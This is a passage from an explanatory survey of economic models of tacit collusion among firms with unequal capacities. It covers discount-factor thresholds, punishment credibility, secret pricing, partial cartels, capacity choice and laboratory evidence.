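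The shortcut stops working when the smallest firm's rivals can serve the whole market without it. In a three-firm market of this kind, Compte and colleagues found that one-shot competition gives the smallest firm more than its proportional profit, provided the largest firm cannot serve the market alone. With capacities of 60, 50 and 10 and M = 100, a constant-share price war can hold the smallest firm's profit to 6.7, which is just enough to deter it from cheating at a δ of 0.5. A permanent return to competition leaves it with more than 6.7, so firms that rely on this simpler threat need a δ above 0.5.

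### Why would a large firm refuse to punish a small one?

All the results on δ* so far assume constant shares. Would unequal firms still find collusion harder if they could use any credible scheme? Compte and colleagues approached this by asking how well the firms could do if they could push every member down to its guaranteed profit. Each firm's collusive profit would then have to be at least (1 − δ)k + δG. Adding this up over all the firms, and remembering that their collusive profits add up to M, gives

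δ ≥ (total relevant capacity − M) / (total relevant capacity − total guaranteed profit).

No arrangement can do better than this.

In the three markets with K = 120, the guaranteed profits are 20, 20 and 20; 40, 10 and 10; and 60, 0 and 0. They total 60 in each market, so the bound is 20/60, or 1/3, in all three. If the firms could always punish one another down to the guaranteed profit, inequality would make no difference here. For example, with capacities of 80, 20 and 20 and a δ of 1/3, the large firm could sell 73.3 units and the small firms 13.3 each, and no firm would want to cheat.

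The difficulty is carrying out the threat against the small firms. Take capacities of 60, 30 and 30. A small firm is guaranteed 10 a period. To hold it to 10, the large firm must start the price war at a price of 1/3 or less, since at any higher price the small firm could undercut it slightly, sell all 30 units and earn more than 10. At 1/3, the large firm earns at most 20 in that period, even if it sells everything it can make. The most generous reward the others could then give it is to let it sell all 60 units at a price of 1 in every later period. With a δ of 1/3, it would average (2/3) × 20 + (1/3) × 60, or 33.3. But it can get 40 by ignoring the plan and charging 1 from the start, so it will refuse to take part, and the small firm knows this.

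A large firm has ample capacity to punish a small rival with a price war but lacks the incentive, because it would give up profit on its whole volume while the small firm would lose little. This obstacle is separate from the large firm's own guaranteed profit, which limits how severely the small firms can punish it. Compte and colleagues mention that Kühn and Motta found a similar result for firms that differ in how many varieties of a product they sell.

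Compte and colleagues generalised this argument in their Proposition 4.2, which covers every credible arrangement, including those where firms choose prices at random. Suppose K is less than M × n/(n − 1). Then no distribution of capacity allows collusion at a price of 1 when δ is below 1/n, but equal firms can collude at that price when δ is exactly 1/n. If the smallest firm has less than (1 − 1/n) times the capacity of the largest (half with two firms, two thirds with three), the threshold for δ is higher than 1/n.

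This is a good deal weaker than the result for constant shares, as a comparison makes clear:

| Claim (K less than M × n/(n − 1)) | With constant shares | With any credible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No distribution has a lower threshold than equal capacities | Proved | Proved |
| Any inequality raises the threshold | Proved | Not true in general |
| Inequality raises the threshold if the smallest firm has less than (1 − 1/n) of the largest firm's capacity | Proved | Proved |
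| The threshold is largest relevant capacity / total relevant capacity | Proved | Only an upper limit |

The second row fails because of cases like the earlier example, where two firms with 62 and 58 units can collude at a δ of one half. The constant-share formula gives 62/120, or 0.517. The gap is tiny in this case but can be larger when the firms are very unequal.

In the earlier example with capacities of 80, 20 and 20, constant shares require a δ of 0.67. Suppose that δ is only 0.6, and that under collusion the large firm sells 70 units and the small firms sell 15 each. After any deviation, all three charge 0.5625 for one period, during which the large firm sells its full 80 units and the small firms sell 10 each. Then they go back to colluding.

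| | Large firm | Each small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit from colluding | 70 | 15 |
| Average profit from undercutting, then being punished | 68 | 14.75 |
| Average profit from the punishment path | 60 | 11.25 |
| Best it can do by breaking the punishment path | 60 | 11.25 |

No firm gains by deviating at any stage, so these firms can collude at 0.6. They do this by letting the large firm run at full capacity during the price war. This compensates it for the low price, and the small firms lose more than they would if shares stayed fixed. The true threshold for this market is therefore no higher than 0.6, and by Proposition 4.2 it is above 1/3. Inequality still makes collusion harder here, but by less than the formula suggests.

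In this arrangement, the large firm also uses 87.5 per cent of its capacity under collusion and the small firms use 75 per cent of theirs, which fits the pattern Lambson found for barely sustainable collusion. Proportional shares are the best division only for firms that keep the same shares during punishment as during collusion.

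## When does inequality help collusion, and what happens to prices when collusion fails?

Inequality weakened punishment in the markets considered so far because the largest firm could always sell to buyers its rivals lacked the capacity to serve. If the rivals can serve every buyer (R is at least M), neither the largest firm nor any other has a guaranteed profit. When all firms charge zero, none can gain by raising its price, because the others can supply the whole market. A price of zero is therefore the one-shot equilibrium, and a permanent return to competition leaves every firm with no profit, which is the harshest possible punishment.

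That leaves only the temptation to vary from one market to another. With nothing to earn under punishment, a firm with sales s and relevant capacity k passes the deviation test if s ≥ (1 − δ)k. The firms' sales add up to M, so adding the conditions together gives M ≥ (1 − δ) × total relevant capacity. Firms that divide sales in proportion to relevant capacity all reach their limits at the same δ, and the threshold is

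δ* = 1 − M / total relevant capacity.

This result doesn't depend on constant shares, because no other arrangement could punish anyone more severely.

Ivaldi and colleagues write that in this case the threshold depends on total capacity, not on how the firms divide it. That is true as long as no firm can serve the whole market alone. In a market of 100 units, a firm with a capacity of 200 can't sell more by undercutting than a firm with a capacity of 100, so the extra 100 isn't counted in the formula. Moving capacity to a firm that can't use it therefore lowers the total used in the formula.

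### Three hundred units for a hundred buyers

The table divides 300 units of capacity among three firms in a market of 100. Sales are in proportion to relevant capacity.

| | 100, 100, 100 | 200, 50, 50 | 260, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant capacities | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 50, 50 | 100, 20, 20 |
| Rivals' capacity (R) | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Sales under collusion | 33.3 each | 50, 25, 25 | 71.4, 14.3, 14.3 |
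| Gain from undercutting, as a share of collusive profit | 200% | 100% | 40% |
| Loss under punishment, as a share of collusive profit | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| δ* | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Between the first market and the second, the two small firms lose 100 units of capacity between them, which halves what each could sell by undercutting. The large firm gains nothing it can use. The temptation to undercut therefore halves, while the punishment stays as harsh because the small firms can still just supply every buyer. In the third market they can't, so the large firm is guaranteed a profit of 60, compared with the 71.4 it earns by colluding. The temptation is smaller still, but the punishment has shrunk even more.

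Where R is below M, the last column uses the earlier formula, the largest relevant capacity divided by total relevant capacity. The two formulas agree where R equals M. If the largest firm's relevant capacity is k, the total is k + M, and 1 − M/(k + M) equals k/(k + M). The threshold therefore doesn't jump at that point, and it is lowest there if only the small firms' capacity varies. Each unit they add up to M strengthens the punishment by more than it adds to the temptation, while each unit beyond M adds only to the temptation.

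The first two thresholds are exact, but the 0.71 assumes constant shares, and firms with 260, 20 and 20 units can collude at a lower δ if they let their shares shift. Suppose δ is 0.65 and they sell 75, 12.5 and 12.5 units when colluding. After any deviation, all three charge one third for a single period, in which every buyer goes to the large firm, and then they return to collusion. Over this punishment path, the large firm averages 60.4, slightly more than its guaranteed 60, and each small firm averages 8.1. Undercutting the collusive price would therefore give the large firm an average of 74.3, against 75 from colluding, and a small firm 12.3, against 12.5. A small firm could also undercut during the price war, but it would earn only 6.7 in that period and delay the return to collusion.

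These very unequal firms can collude at a δ of 0.65, while three equal firms with 100 units each cannot under any arrangement. The constant-share formula gives the opposite ranking, with collusion easier among the equal firms.

Once shares can shift, inequality must be more extreme to make collusion harder than it is among equals. An example is a market with capacities of 296, 2 and 2 and a δ of 2/3, which is just high enough for equal firms to collude. The large firm has a guaranteed profit of 96, so it won't start a price war at a price below 0.88, even if it could then have the whole market at a price of 1 forever. A small firm can therefore keep an average profit of at least 1.76 under any punishment by undercutting 0.88. To resist cheating, each small firm needs collusive sales of at least 1.84, and the large firm needs at least 97.3. Together they need 101 buyers, but the market has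 only 100.

### Which distribution most favours collusion?

Compte and colleagues answer this for any fixed total capacity in their Proposition 4.1, which assumes constant shares. For three firms and M = 100, the answer has three parts:

| Total capacity K | Distribution with the lowest δ* | That δ* |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 and up to 150 | Equal capacities | 1/3 |
| Over 150 and up to 200 | Any in which the two smaller firms have at least 100 between them | 1 − 100/K |
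| Over 200 | The two smaller firms have exactly 100 between them and the largest has the rest | 1/2 |

The first priority in dividing capacity to support collusion is to bring the small firms' combined capacity up to M, if possible, because that makes the punishment as harsh as it can be. When total capacity K is 150 or less, only an equal division brings them as close to M as possible. When K is larger, several divisions may allow equally harsh punishment, and the best of these has the least relevant capacity. Once K passes 200, that means giving the largest firm everything the others don't need for a price war. How the two small firms split their 100 units makes no difference, so 200, 90 and 10 is as good for collusion as 200, 50 and 50.

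The last row changes when there are only two firms. If K is above 200, δ* is one half for every division that leaves the smaller firm with at least 100 units, because each firm's relevant capacity is then 100, however much more it owns.

Proposition 4.2, which allows any credible arrangement, confirms the last row. Its proof starts from the bound on δ that would apply if firms could push one another down to their guaranteed profits. When K is more than 2M, that bound is never below one half. With three or more firms, it equals one half only if the largest firm can serve the whole market and the others together have no more than M. If the others have less than M, reaching the bound would require holding each of them to zero profit. To do that, the large firm would have to charge zero in every period, and it would refuse because it can earn M − R by charging 1. A threshold of one half is therefore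 possible only when R = M. In the example with 260, 20 and 20 units, the shifting shares can bring the threshold below 0.71, but not to the 0.50 of the best distribution.

### Transfers, new capacity and falling demand

The same capacity change can help collusion in one market and hurt it in another. The next table shows whether small changes help or hurt collusion under constant shares, assuming every firm except the largest has less capacity than M.

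| Change | R below M, largest firm below M | R below M, largest firm above M | R above M, largest firm below M | R above M, largest firm above M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller firm adds capacity | Easier | Easier | Harder | Harder |
| The largest firm adds capacity | Harder | No change | Harder | No change |
| A smaller firm transfers capacity to the largest | Harder | Harder | No change | Easier |
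| Demand falls | No change | Easier | Harder | Harder |

In the first row, a small firm in the market with capacities of 80, 20 and 20 lowers δ* from 0.67 to 0.57 by building another 20 units, because it can now do more damage in a price war. If three firms have 60 units each, any two can already serve all 100 buyers, and a firm that builds another 20 units raises δ* from 0.44 to 0.50.

A transfer of capacity can also move a market from one column to another. Suppose the three firms again start with 60 units each, and two of them give 10 units each to the third. With capacities of 80, 50 and 50, δ* is still 0.44, because the total hasn't changed and the smaller two can still supply everyone. If each then gives the largest firm another 5 units, the smaller two fall 10 units short of supplying everyone, the largest firm gains a guaranteed profit, and δ* rises to 0.50.

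Falling demand can also make collusion easier at first and harder later, even if no firm's capacity changes. With capacities of 80, 20 and 20, δ* stays at 0.67 as M drops from 100 to 80, then falls to 0.50 at M = 40, where the two small firms can together serve the whole market. As M drops further, δ* rises again, reaching 0.67 at M = 20, where each firm could supply every buyer alone.

A small firm's capacity has an uneven effect in other models too. Madio and Pignataro (2022), in *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm*, studied two firms with unlimited capacity and a third with limited capacity, all choosing quantities rather than prices. A very small third firm has no reason to cheat, because it can sell everything it makes anyway. As it grows, collusion becomes harder because the others have to hold back more output to make room for it. At intermediate sizes collusion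 becomes easier again, because the firm has enough capacity to be a threat if the cartel fails but too little to gain much by cheating. Madio and Pignataro wrongly summarise Compte and colleagues as finding that unequal capacities help collusion when total capacity is limited. Compte and colleagues found that inequality can help only when capacity is plentiful.

### What buyers pay when firms don't collude

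A high δ* means firms are less likely to collude, but buyers don't necessarily pay a low price, because the price without collusion also depends on how capacity is divided.

When R is below M, firm i earns k_i × (M − R)/k_n in one-shot competition, where k_n is the largest firm's capacity. Adding up over all firms gives a total profit of K × (M − R)/k_n. Production costs nothing, so this is also what buyers spend, and between them they buy M units. The average price, weighted by sales, is therefore

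average one-shot price = (M − R) × K / (M × k_n).

Fonseca and Normann derive this formula and show that, for a given total capacity, the price rises with the capacity of the largest firm. Since M − R equals k_n − (K − M), the formula can be written as (K/M) × (1 − (K − M)/k_n). With K and M fixed, the price depends only on (K − M)/k_n, the excess capacity as a fraction of the largest firm's capacity. As the largest firm's capacity grows, this fraction falls, so the firm has less to lose by charging 1 and serving the remaining customers, and it is less willing to cut its price. The other firms can then charge more as well.

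Below are the constant-share threshold and the average one-shot price for the markets with 120 and 300 units in total. When the largest firm has more than 100 units, the formula uses its relevant capacity.

| Capacities | δ* | Average one-shot price |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 60, 30, 30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80, 20, 20 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 200, 50, 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
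| 260, 20, 20 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

δ* is the same in a market where the firms have 80, 20 and 20 units of capacity as in one where each firm has 100. If collusion fails, the average price is 0.90 in the first market and zero in the second. A dominant firm with weak rivals hardly needs collusion, since it can get prices close to the monopoly level without their cooperation.

In the top three rows the two columns rise together, so the equal division is both the easiest for collusion and the cheapest for buyers if the firms don't collude. Fonseca and Normann conclude that the effect on prices of enlarging the largest firm is ambiguous. (The formal proposition in their article says that δ* falls when this firm grows, but their formula and the surrounding text have it rising.) They add that the ambiguity disappears once δ is known. Suppose capacities change from 40, 40 and 40 to 80, 20 and 20, and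 the firms keep constant shares and collude whenever they can:

| δ | Average price with 40, 40, 40 | Average price with 80, 20, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Buyers gain from the change only in the middle row, by 0.10, and they lose 0.30 in the top row. If we knew only that the unequal firms would not collude, the unequal market would be better for buyers on average only if the equal firms had more than a three-in-four chance of colluding.

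When capacity is plentiful, moving three firms from 100 units each to 200, 50 and 50 leaves the one-shot price at zero and lowers δ*, so the change can only hurt buyers.

Compte and colleagues describe in a footnote how the best sustainable price changes as the small firms shrink. Suppose that the largest firm has at least 100 units, M is 100 and δ is 0.6. Under constant shares, the firms can charge 1 when R is between 67 and 150. If R falls just below 67, collusion fails and the average price drops to about 0.56. As R falls further, the average price rises to 0.64 at R = 60, 0.84 at R = 40, 0.96 at R = 20 and 1 when the small firms have gone. They remark that collusion is "not a very relevant issue" when the small firms have very little capacity, since profits are then close to the monopoly level even without it.

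The price formula can underestimate the average price when one firm is very small, as in the earlier example with capacities of 60, 50 and 10. Hirata (2009), in *Asymmetric Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly and Mergers*, found that in unequal three-firm markets the smallest firm may never price as low as its rivals sometimes do, and may earn more than it could guarantee itself against any sensible pricing by them. The formula gives an average price of 0.80 for the example, but the true average is somewhat higher because the smallest firm earns more than the formula accounts for.

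Competition authorities call a price rise a unilateral effect if it comes from one firm's own market power, and a coordinated effect if it comes from easier collusion. Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, point out that only one of these effects can matter at a time in the model of Compte and colleagues, because firms either sustain the monopoly price in every period or cannot collude at any price. Successful collusion in that model is always at least as bad for buyers as a dominant firm, since only a complete monopoly would charge the monopoly price. Röller and Mano, cited by Garrod and Olczak, argue more generally that buyers should benefit from a merger that breaks up collusion by strengthening one firm. The argument relies on collusion working perfectly, but Garrod and Olczak found that when demand is uncertain enough and firms cannot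 see one another's prices, equal firms that collude can charge less on average than unequal firms that compete.

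## Does the result hold under other assumptions?

The models so far assume that every firm sees its rivals' prices, so firms can punish undercutting in the next period. In many markets, particularly where businesses sell to other businesses, firms agree prices with their customers in private. A firm that loses sales then can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or buyers want less. Garrod and Olczak (2017) add this problem to the model of Compte and colleagues. Demand varies at random, and each firm sees only its own price and sales. Buyers see every price, and when prices are equal, each firm's share of buyers is proportional to its capacity.

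### Secret prices and uncertain demand

Suppose three firms have 40 units of capacity each, and the number of buyers in a period is equally likely to be anything from 94 to 106. If all three charge 1, each sells a third of the total, between 31.3 and 35.3 units. If one undercuts the others, it sells 40 and the other two split the remaining buyers equally. At most 66 buyers remain, so neither of the two sells more than 33 units. A firm that sells more than 33 therefore knows that nobody has undercut it, while a firm that sells 33 or fewer can't be sure. Garrod and Olczak call this cut-off the firm's trigger level.

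Sales fall to the trigger level whenever there are 99 buyers or fewer, which happens in about 42 per cent of periods even if no firm cheats. The firms have to start a price war each time, because if they ignored low sales, any of them could undercut the others, who would blame weak demand. The firms know that nobody cheats in equilibrium, but they stay honest only because low sales always lead to a price war. Edward Green and Robert Porter described price wars of this kind in 1984, in a model with equal firms.

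The firms can start the price war without communicating. When prices are equal, all firms use the same fraction of their capacity, so their sales reach the trigger levels together. A firm that has undercut the others sells everything it can make, and can infer from this that the others' sales are low.

If demand varies little enough, honest firms never sell as little as they would if a rival undercut them. In the example, this holds when the number of buyers stays between 96 and 104. Firms can then detect cheating perfectly, and the critical discount factor, δ*, is again the largest firm's share of total capacity.

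Undercutting is hardest to detect when the smallest firm does it. Suppose there are 100 buyers and three firms with capacities of 60, 30 and 30. Each firm uses 83 per cent of its capacity while all three collude. If the firm with 60 units undercuts, the others use only 67 per cent of theirs. If a firm with 30 units undercuts, the others still use 78 per cent, which is easier to mistake for an ordinary dip in demand. The trigger levels must be high enough to detect undercutting by the smallest firm, so there are more false alarms when that firm is smaller. If the number of buyers varies between 96 and 104, three firms with 40 units each have no false alarms, but firms with 60, 30 and 30 have them in a third of their collusive periods.

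The largest firm affects how much a war hurts. Garrod and Olczak have the firms return to the one-shot equilibrium for a number of periods, and every firm's profit in that equilibrium rises with the capacity of the largest. If f is the chance of a false alarm in a collusive period, their threshold is

δ* = (k_n/K) / (1 − f).

With 96 to 104 buyers, the critical discount factor δ* is 0.75 for capacities of 60, 30 and 30. It is only 0.63 for capacities of 50, 40 and 30, although false alarms are equally common because the smallest firm is the same size.

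Once the firms are patient enough to collude, however, the largest firm's size has no effect on the average price they obtain. At a δ of 0.9, firms with 50, 40 and 30 units of capacity need price wars of about two periods, while firms with 60, 30 and 30 need about four, but both groups obtain an average price of 0.90. A larger firm makes each period of war less costly, but the war must then last longer to deter cheating, and the two effects cancel exactly. Only the smallest firm's size affects this average, so larger firms might gain by selling it some of their capacity.

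The next table compares average prices for firms with equal and unequal capacities as demand becomes more variable. It assumes that δ is 0.9 and that the firms collude whenever they can.

| Buyers per period | False alarms with 40, 40, 40 | Average price with 40, 40, 40 | False alarms with 60, 30, 30 | Average price with 60, 30, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 to 102 | None | 1.00 | None | 1.00 |
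| 96 to 104 | None | 1.00 | 33% | 0.90 |
| 94 to 106 | 42% | 0.86 | No collusion | 0.80 |
| 92 to 108 | 63% | 0.67 | No collusion | 0.80 |

In the last row, the equal firms collude but still charge less on average than the unequal firms, which compete. The equal firms' collusion lasts fewer than two periods on average before low sales trigger a price war of about 21 periods. Their average price is 0.67, only slightly above the 0.60 they would charge without colluding. If demand can move more than about 8.6 units either side of 100, the equal firms can't collude at all.

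Garrod and Olczak prove that such a reversal always occurs when demand swings are large enough to bring the equal firms close to this limit. We therefore can't presume that a collusive market is worse for buyers than one with a dominant firm, although the result holds only when collusion barely works. Olczak had already made the same point in *Unilateral versus coordinated effects* (2009), using a simpler rule for starting price wars, and also found that suspicion of the smallest firm causes most breakdowns.

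Garrod and Olczak's 2017 model excludes markets with plentiful capacity, where inequality can help collusion. They assume that the combined capacity of the smallest firm's rivals never exceeds market demand, even when demand is at its lowest. With three firms, this means demand never falls below two thirds of total capacity. They also assume that a firm can't hide its cheating by cutting its price and then turning customers away. They think this suits cartels in which senior managers set the price while sales staff, who know nothing of the agreement, fill every order. Their main results still hold if a cheating firm can limit its sales to some extent, provided that large firms find this harder than small ones.

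### Quantities, costs and product lines

The smallest firm matters for a different reason in Vasconcelos's *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers* (2005), where firms choose quantities rather than prices. Having more assets lowers a firm's cost of producing any given amount but does not raise any limit on its output. Bos and Harrington (2010) explain in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* that in this model the smallest firm has the strongest incentive to break a collusive agreement, and the largest has the strongest incentive to abandon a punishment.

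Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and the cost to a firm of producing one more unit equals its output divided by its share of the industry's assets. One firm owns 80 per cent of the assets and the other 20 per cent. Their joint profit is highest when the large firm produces 26.7 units and the small firm 6.7, at a price of 66.7. The small firm could then raise its profit by 15 per cent by expanding to 10.5 units, while the large firm could raise its own by at most half a per cent. The large firm gains less because extra output lowers the price of everything a firm sells, and it sells most of what the market buys.

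The large firm is less reliable in a price war because it has more to gain by abandoning it. If the two firms punish cheating by producing 80 and 20 units, the price falls to zero. The large firm could then raise the price to 55 by cutting its output to its most profitable level, while the small firm could raise it only to 17 by doing the same.

Vasconcelos finds that moving assets from the largest firm to the smallest makes collusion easier to sustain, and concludes that mergers which make asset holdings more unequal hinder it. In the model of Compte and colleagues, by contrast, where market shares are proportional to capacity, every firm gains the same percentage by undercutting, at least when none can serve the market alone. Shrinking the smallest firm has no effect there unless its capacity goes to the largest.

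Kühn (2004), in *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets*, finds that the large and small firms play similar roles when they differ in the number of products they own rather than in capacity. Suppose a market has ten brands that buyers regard as imperfect substitutes. If a firm with eight brands cuts its prices, it can win customers from only two rival brands, and those customers are spread over its own eight. A firm with two brands can win customers from eight, so its sales per brand rise by more. The large firm is again harder to hold to a punishment, because it prefers to keep its prices up.

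Kühn first considers arrangements in which all firms charge the same price in every period, including during punishments. The highest price the firms can sustain then falls if the largest firm acquires products while the smallest stays the same size, and rises if the smallest firm acquires them. A large enough firm can't take part in collusion, because it would always rather keep its own prices high than punish a smaller rival.

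When firms can charge different prices and use any credible punishment, the effect of inequality on prices is more complicated. Kühn computed this case numerically for two firms, using a standard bargaining rule to choose among the many possible outcomes. When the firms are fairly equal, moving products from one to the other lowers the smaller firm's prices and raises the larger firm's. Where collusion is easy, the average price can rise above the monopoly level. The firms' profits fall at first, as the simpler analysis predicts, but rise again once the firms are very unequal and each charges roughly what it would choose on its own. Kühn therefore warns against relying on symmetric punishments to study unequal firms. Compte and colleagues' assumption of constant shares is a similar simplification, and it too exaggerates the effect of inequality in some markets.

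Kühn also points out that when firms compete in several markets, inequality in one can offset inequality in another. If one firm has most of the products in the first market and its rival has most of them in the second, neither may be dominant overall. A merger that creates this pattern could make collusion easier even if the merging firms never competed with each other.

In Madio and Pignataro's model, two firms have unlimited capacity and one has limited capacity. Reducing the limited firm's capacity makes collusion harder only until that firm is small enough, whereas the earlier results suggest that it always does. The table applies the model to a market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity, the products are identical, production costs nothing and any cheating leads to permanent competition.

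| Capacity of the limited firm | δ that the two large firms need | δ that the limited firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | – |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 16.7 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 33.3 or more | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The turning point is 16.7 units, the amount each firm would sell under collusion if all three had ample capacity. Above that, the large firms give up no more sales to the third firm, and its extra capacity only makes a price war worse for them. In every row, whether the cartel holds depends on the large firms' patience, because the limited firm never needs to be more patient than they do.

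The peak of 0.82 applies only if the cartel must include the small firm. If the two large firms leave it out and let it sell its 16.7 units, they need a δ of only 0.53, and each earns 868 instead of 833. They do better by excluding the small firm whenever it has less than about 18 units of capacity. The small firm does better by staying out if it has more than about 21. Between those sizes, all three prefer the full cartel if they are patient enough to sustain it.

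### Cartels that leave some firms out

Bos and Harrington return to price competition and let each firm decide whether to join the cartel. Members charge a common price and divide their sales in proportion to capacity, while each outsider charges slightly less and sells everything it can make. A firm that joins brings more capacity under the cartel's control, which raises the price, but it has to cut its own sales. Bos and Harrington call a cartel stable if no member would rather leave and no outsider would rather join. A very small firm stays out because it would hardly affect the price but would still have to leave much of its capacity idle. If a firm profits from joining, so does any larger firm.

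In one example, buyers want 100 × (1 − p) units at a price of p, and production costs nothing. Seven firms have capacities of 45, 45, 25, 20, 15, 15 and 15, and δ is 0.95. The two largest can form a stable cartel, but the other five sell 90 units between them, so the cartel's best price is only 0.05. The table shows what a third firm would earn by joining this cartel and by staying out.

| Capacity of the third firm | Price if it joins | Its profit inside | Its profit outside |
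|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.175 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 45 | 0.275 | 2.52 | 2.25 |

None of the seven firms has reason to join the two largest in the cartel, but if the firms with 25 and 20 units merged, the new firm would join and the price would rise from 0.05 to 0.275. A merger between two of the firms with 15 units would change nothing, because a firm with 30 units would still earn more outside the cartel. Moving a little capacity between the two largest firms would also change nothing, since both would remain members and the cartel's total capacity would stay the same. Bos and Harrington conclude that mergers between medium-sized firms may do the most to help collusion.

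This conclusion depends partly on how much capacity the market has. Bos and Harrington assume that any firm's rivals could serve everyone who would buy at a price equal to cost, so every firm expects no profit after cheating. No firm, however large, can then weaken the punishment. Weakened punishment was the main obstacle to collusion among unequal firms when capacity was scarce. Bos and Harrington also assume that no single firm could supply everyone who would buy at the monopoly price. With linear demand, the two assumptions together require at least four firms.

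The prediction that cartels consist of the largest firms also depends on the shape of demand. *Partial Cartels and Mergers with Heterogeneous Firms* (Gomez-Martinez, 2017) replaces sloping demand with a fixed number of buyers who will all pay up to the same maximum price. Every effective cartel then charges that maximum, so a firm gains by joining only if the cartel would fail without it. With 100 buyers and capacities of 50, 50, 20, 20 and 20, the two largest firms can form a stable cartel, but so can one firm with 50 units and one with 20. In either cartel, if one member left, the outsiders could serve the whole market, so a firm's size matters only in determining whether the cartel needs it.

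Bos and Harrington allow for stable cartels that leave out some of the largest firms even under sloping demand, though they consider these less likely. *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity* (Zhao, 2016) offers one reason why a large firm might stay out. When firms also choose their capacity, those of middling productivity may be the only ones that benefit from joining. The least productive can't compete well for a share of the cartel's output, so they earn more outside it, as do the most productive.

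The threat of prosecution can also change which firms join a cartel. Bos and Harrington (2014), in *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, found that a competition authority makes the most inclusive stable cartels smaller, because some small firms stay out. But it can enlarge the least inclusive stable cartels, which may raise the collusive price.

### When firms choose their capacity

Firms partly choose their own capacity, and those that hope to collude may build more than they intend to use. Suppose two firms each choose a capacity once and then set prices in every period. As in the example with seven firms, buyers want 100 × (1 − p) units at a price of p and production costs nothing. The buyers who will pay most buy first. If each firm builds 25 units, they can charge the monopoly price of 0.5 and sell everything, earning 12.5 each. Neither can gain by undercutting, because it already sells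 all it can produce.

When firms choose their capacities, the temptation to overbuild arises before they set prices. A firm that built 37.5 units while its rival built 25 could charge 0.375, sell all its output and earn 14.1 in every period, and the rival would have no spare capacity to punish it with. If each firm builds 60 units instead, it can hold its rival to a guaranteed profit of 4, however much the rival builds. Capacity that stands idle during collusion can therefore deter overbuilding as well as undercutting.

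In *Dynamic Duopoly: Prices and Quantities* (1987), Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna established that all firms carry excess capacity in every collusive equilibrium of their model, according to Davidson and Deneckere's *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (1990). Davidson and Deneckere used the same model but considered only equilibria in which firms collude on price and not on investment. Firms in their analysis can't change their capacity once they have chosen it, so a firm that builds too little can't expand to punish a rival that cheats. Compte and colleagues cite Davidson and Deneckere's work as showing that unequal capacities make collusion harder for two firms.

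Spare capacity also increases what a firm can gain by undercutting, but in the example above the stronger punishment matters more. The δ* for the monopoly price falls from 0.83 when each firm has 30 units to 0.68 with 40, 0.60 with 60 and 0.50 with 100. This happens because demand falls gradually, as the first section mentioned. With a fixed number of buyers, the two effects cancel. Two equal firms would then have less reason to build spare capacity, because they can charge the monopoly price without colluding when their combined capacity is just enough to serve the market.

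Other work casts doubt on whether excess capacity helps firms collude. *Cartel stability under capacity constraints* argues that models of this kind consider only whether firms would keep to an agreement, not whether they would want to take part. Once the analysis includes that decision, large cartels can't survive when excess capacity is high, and more excess capacity goes with a lower collusive price. Fonseca and Normann also found that higher capacity led to lower prices in laboratory markets.

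The best amount of capacity also depends on which buyers the cheaper firm serves. Notsu considers the case where buyers with the lowest willingness to pay are served first, which lets two colluding firms earn more by charging different prices. In a market of 100 potential buyers, sufficiently patient firms would want about 33 units each. Their joint profit would then be 33, compared with 28 if they had 60 units each. They would rather scrap their extra capacity than keep it as a threat, since they are patient enough to collude without it.

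### What recurs across the models

A very large firm makes punishment less effective in several of these models, for different reasons. When its rivals have limited capacity, they can't take away all its customers. When firms choose quantities, the large firm would rather cut its output than keep the price low, and when it owns most of the products, it would rather keep its prices high. The effect also holds when prices are secret. But it depends on the large firm having a profitable alternative to the price war, which it lacks when its rivals can serve the whole market.

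Results for the smallest firm vary more across models. Its capacity has no separate effect in the constant-share formula when capacity is scarce, but it affects detection when prices are secret and the temptation to deviate when firms compete in quantities or own different numbers of products. If firms can stay outside the cartel, very small firms may not matter at all, and medium-sized firms matter more.

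Equality isn't always best for collusion, even leaving aside markets with plentiful capacity. In *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012) assume that the firm organising a cartel must pay a fixed cost that it can't share. That firm needs a large enough share of the collusive profit to cover the cost, but the other firms need enough to stay in the cartel. They find that moderate inequality is then the most favourable to collusion. Blocking mergers that make firms more equal could therefore make collusion more likely, by leading firms to choose mergers that leave the market moderately unequal.

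## What happens when people play these games in the laboratory?

Firms that differ in capacity usually differ in costs, products and customers too, so researchers can seldom isolate the effect of how capacity is divided from market data. In a laboratory, they can shift capacity between firms and hold everything else constant. Fonseca and Normann did this with 60 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, for their 2008 article, which also contains the shorter derivation of δ*.

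Each participant ran one firm in a market with 300 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 100 for a unit. Production cost nothing, and the total capacity in each market was always 402 units. The experimenters varied the number of firms and whether their capacities were equal, and ran six markets of each kind. Participants knew all the rules, kept the same rivals throughout and saw every firm's price after each period. They played at least 30 periods, after which the game continued for another period with probability 5/6 each time. The observed prices below leave out the first ten periods, when participants were still learning.

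| Capacities | Predicted one-shot price | δ* | Observed average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 32.00 | 0.33 | 64.69 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 47.91 | 0.40 | 43.56 |
| 201, 201 | 66.00 | 0.50 | 78.44 |
| 268, 134 | 83.00 | 0.67 | 73.39 |

(For the second market, the article's own formula gives a one-shot price of 48.58, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

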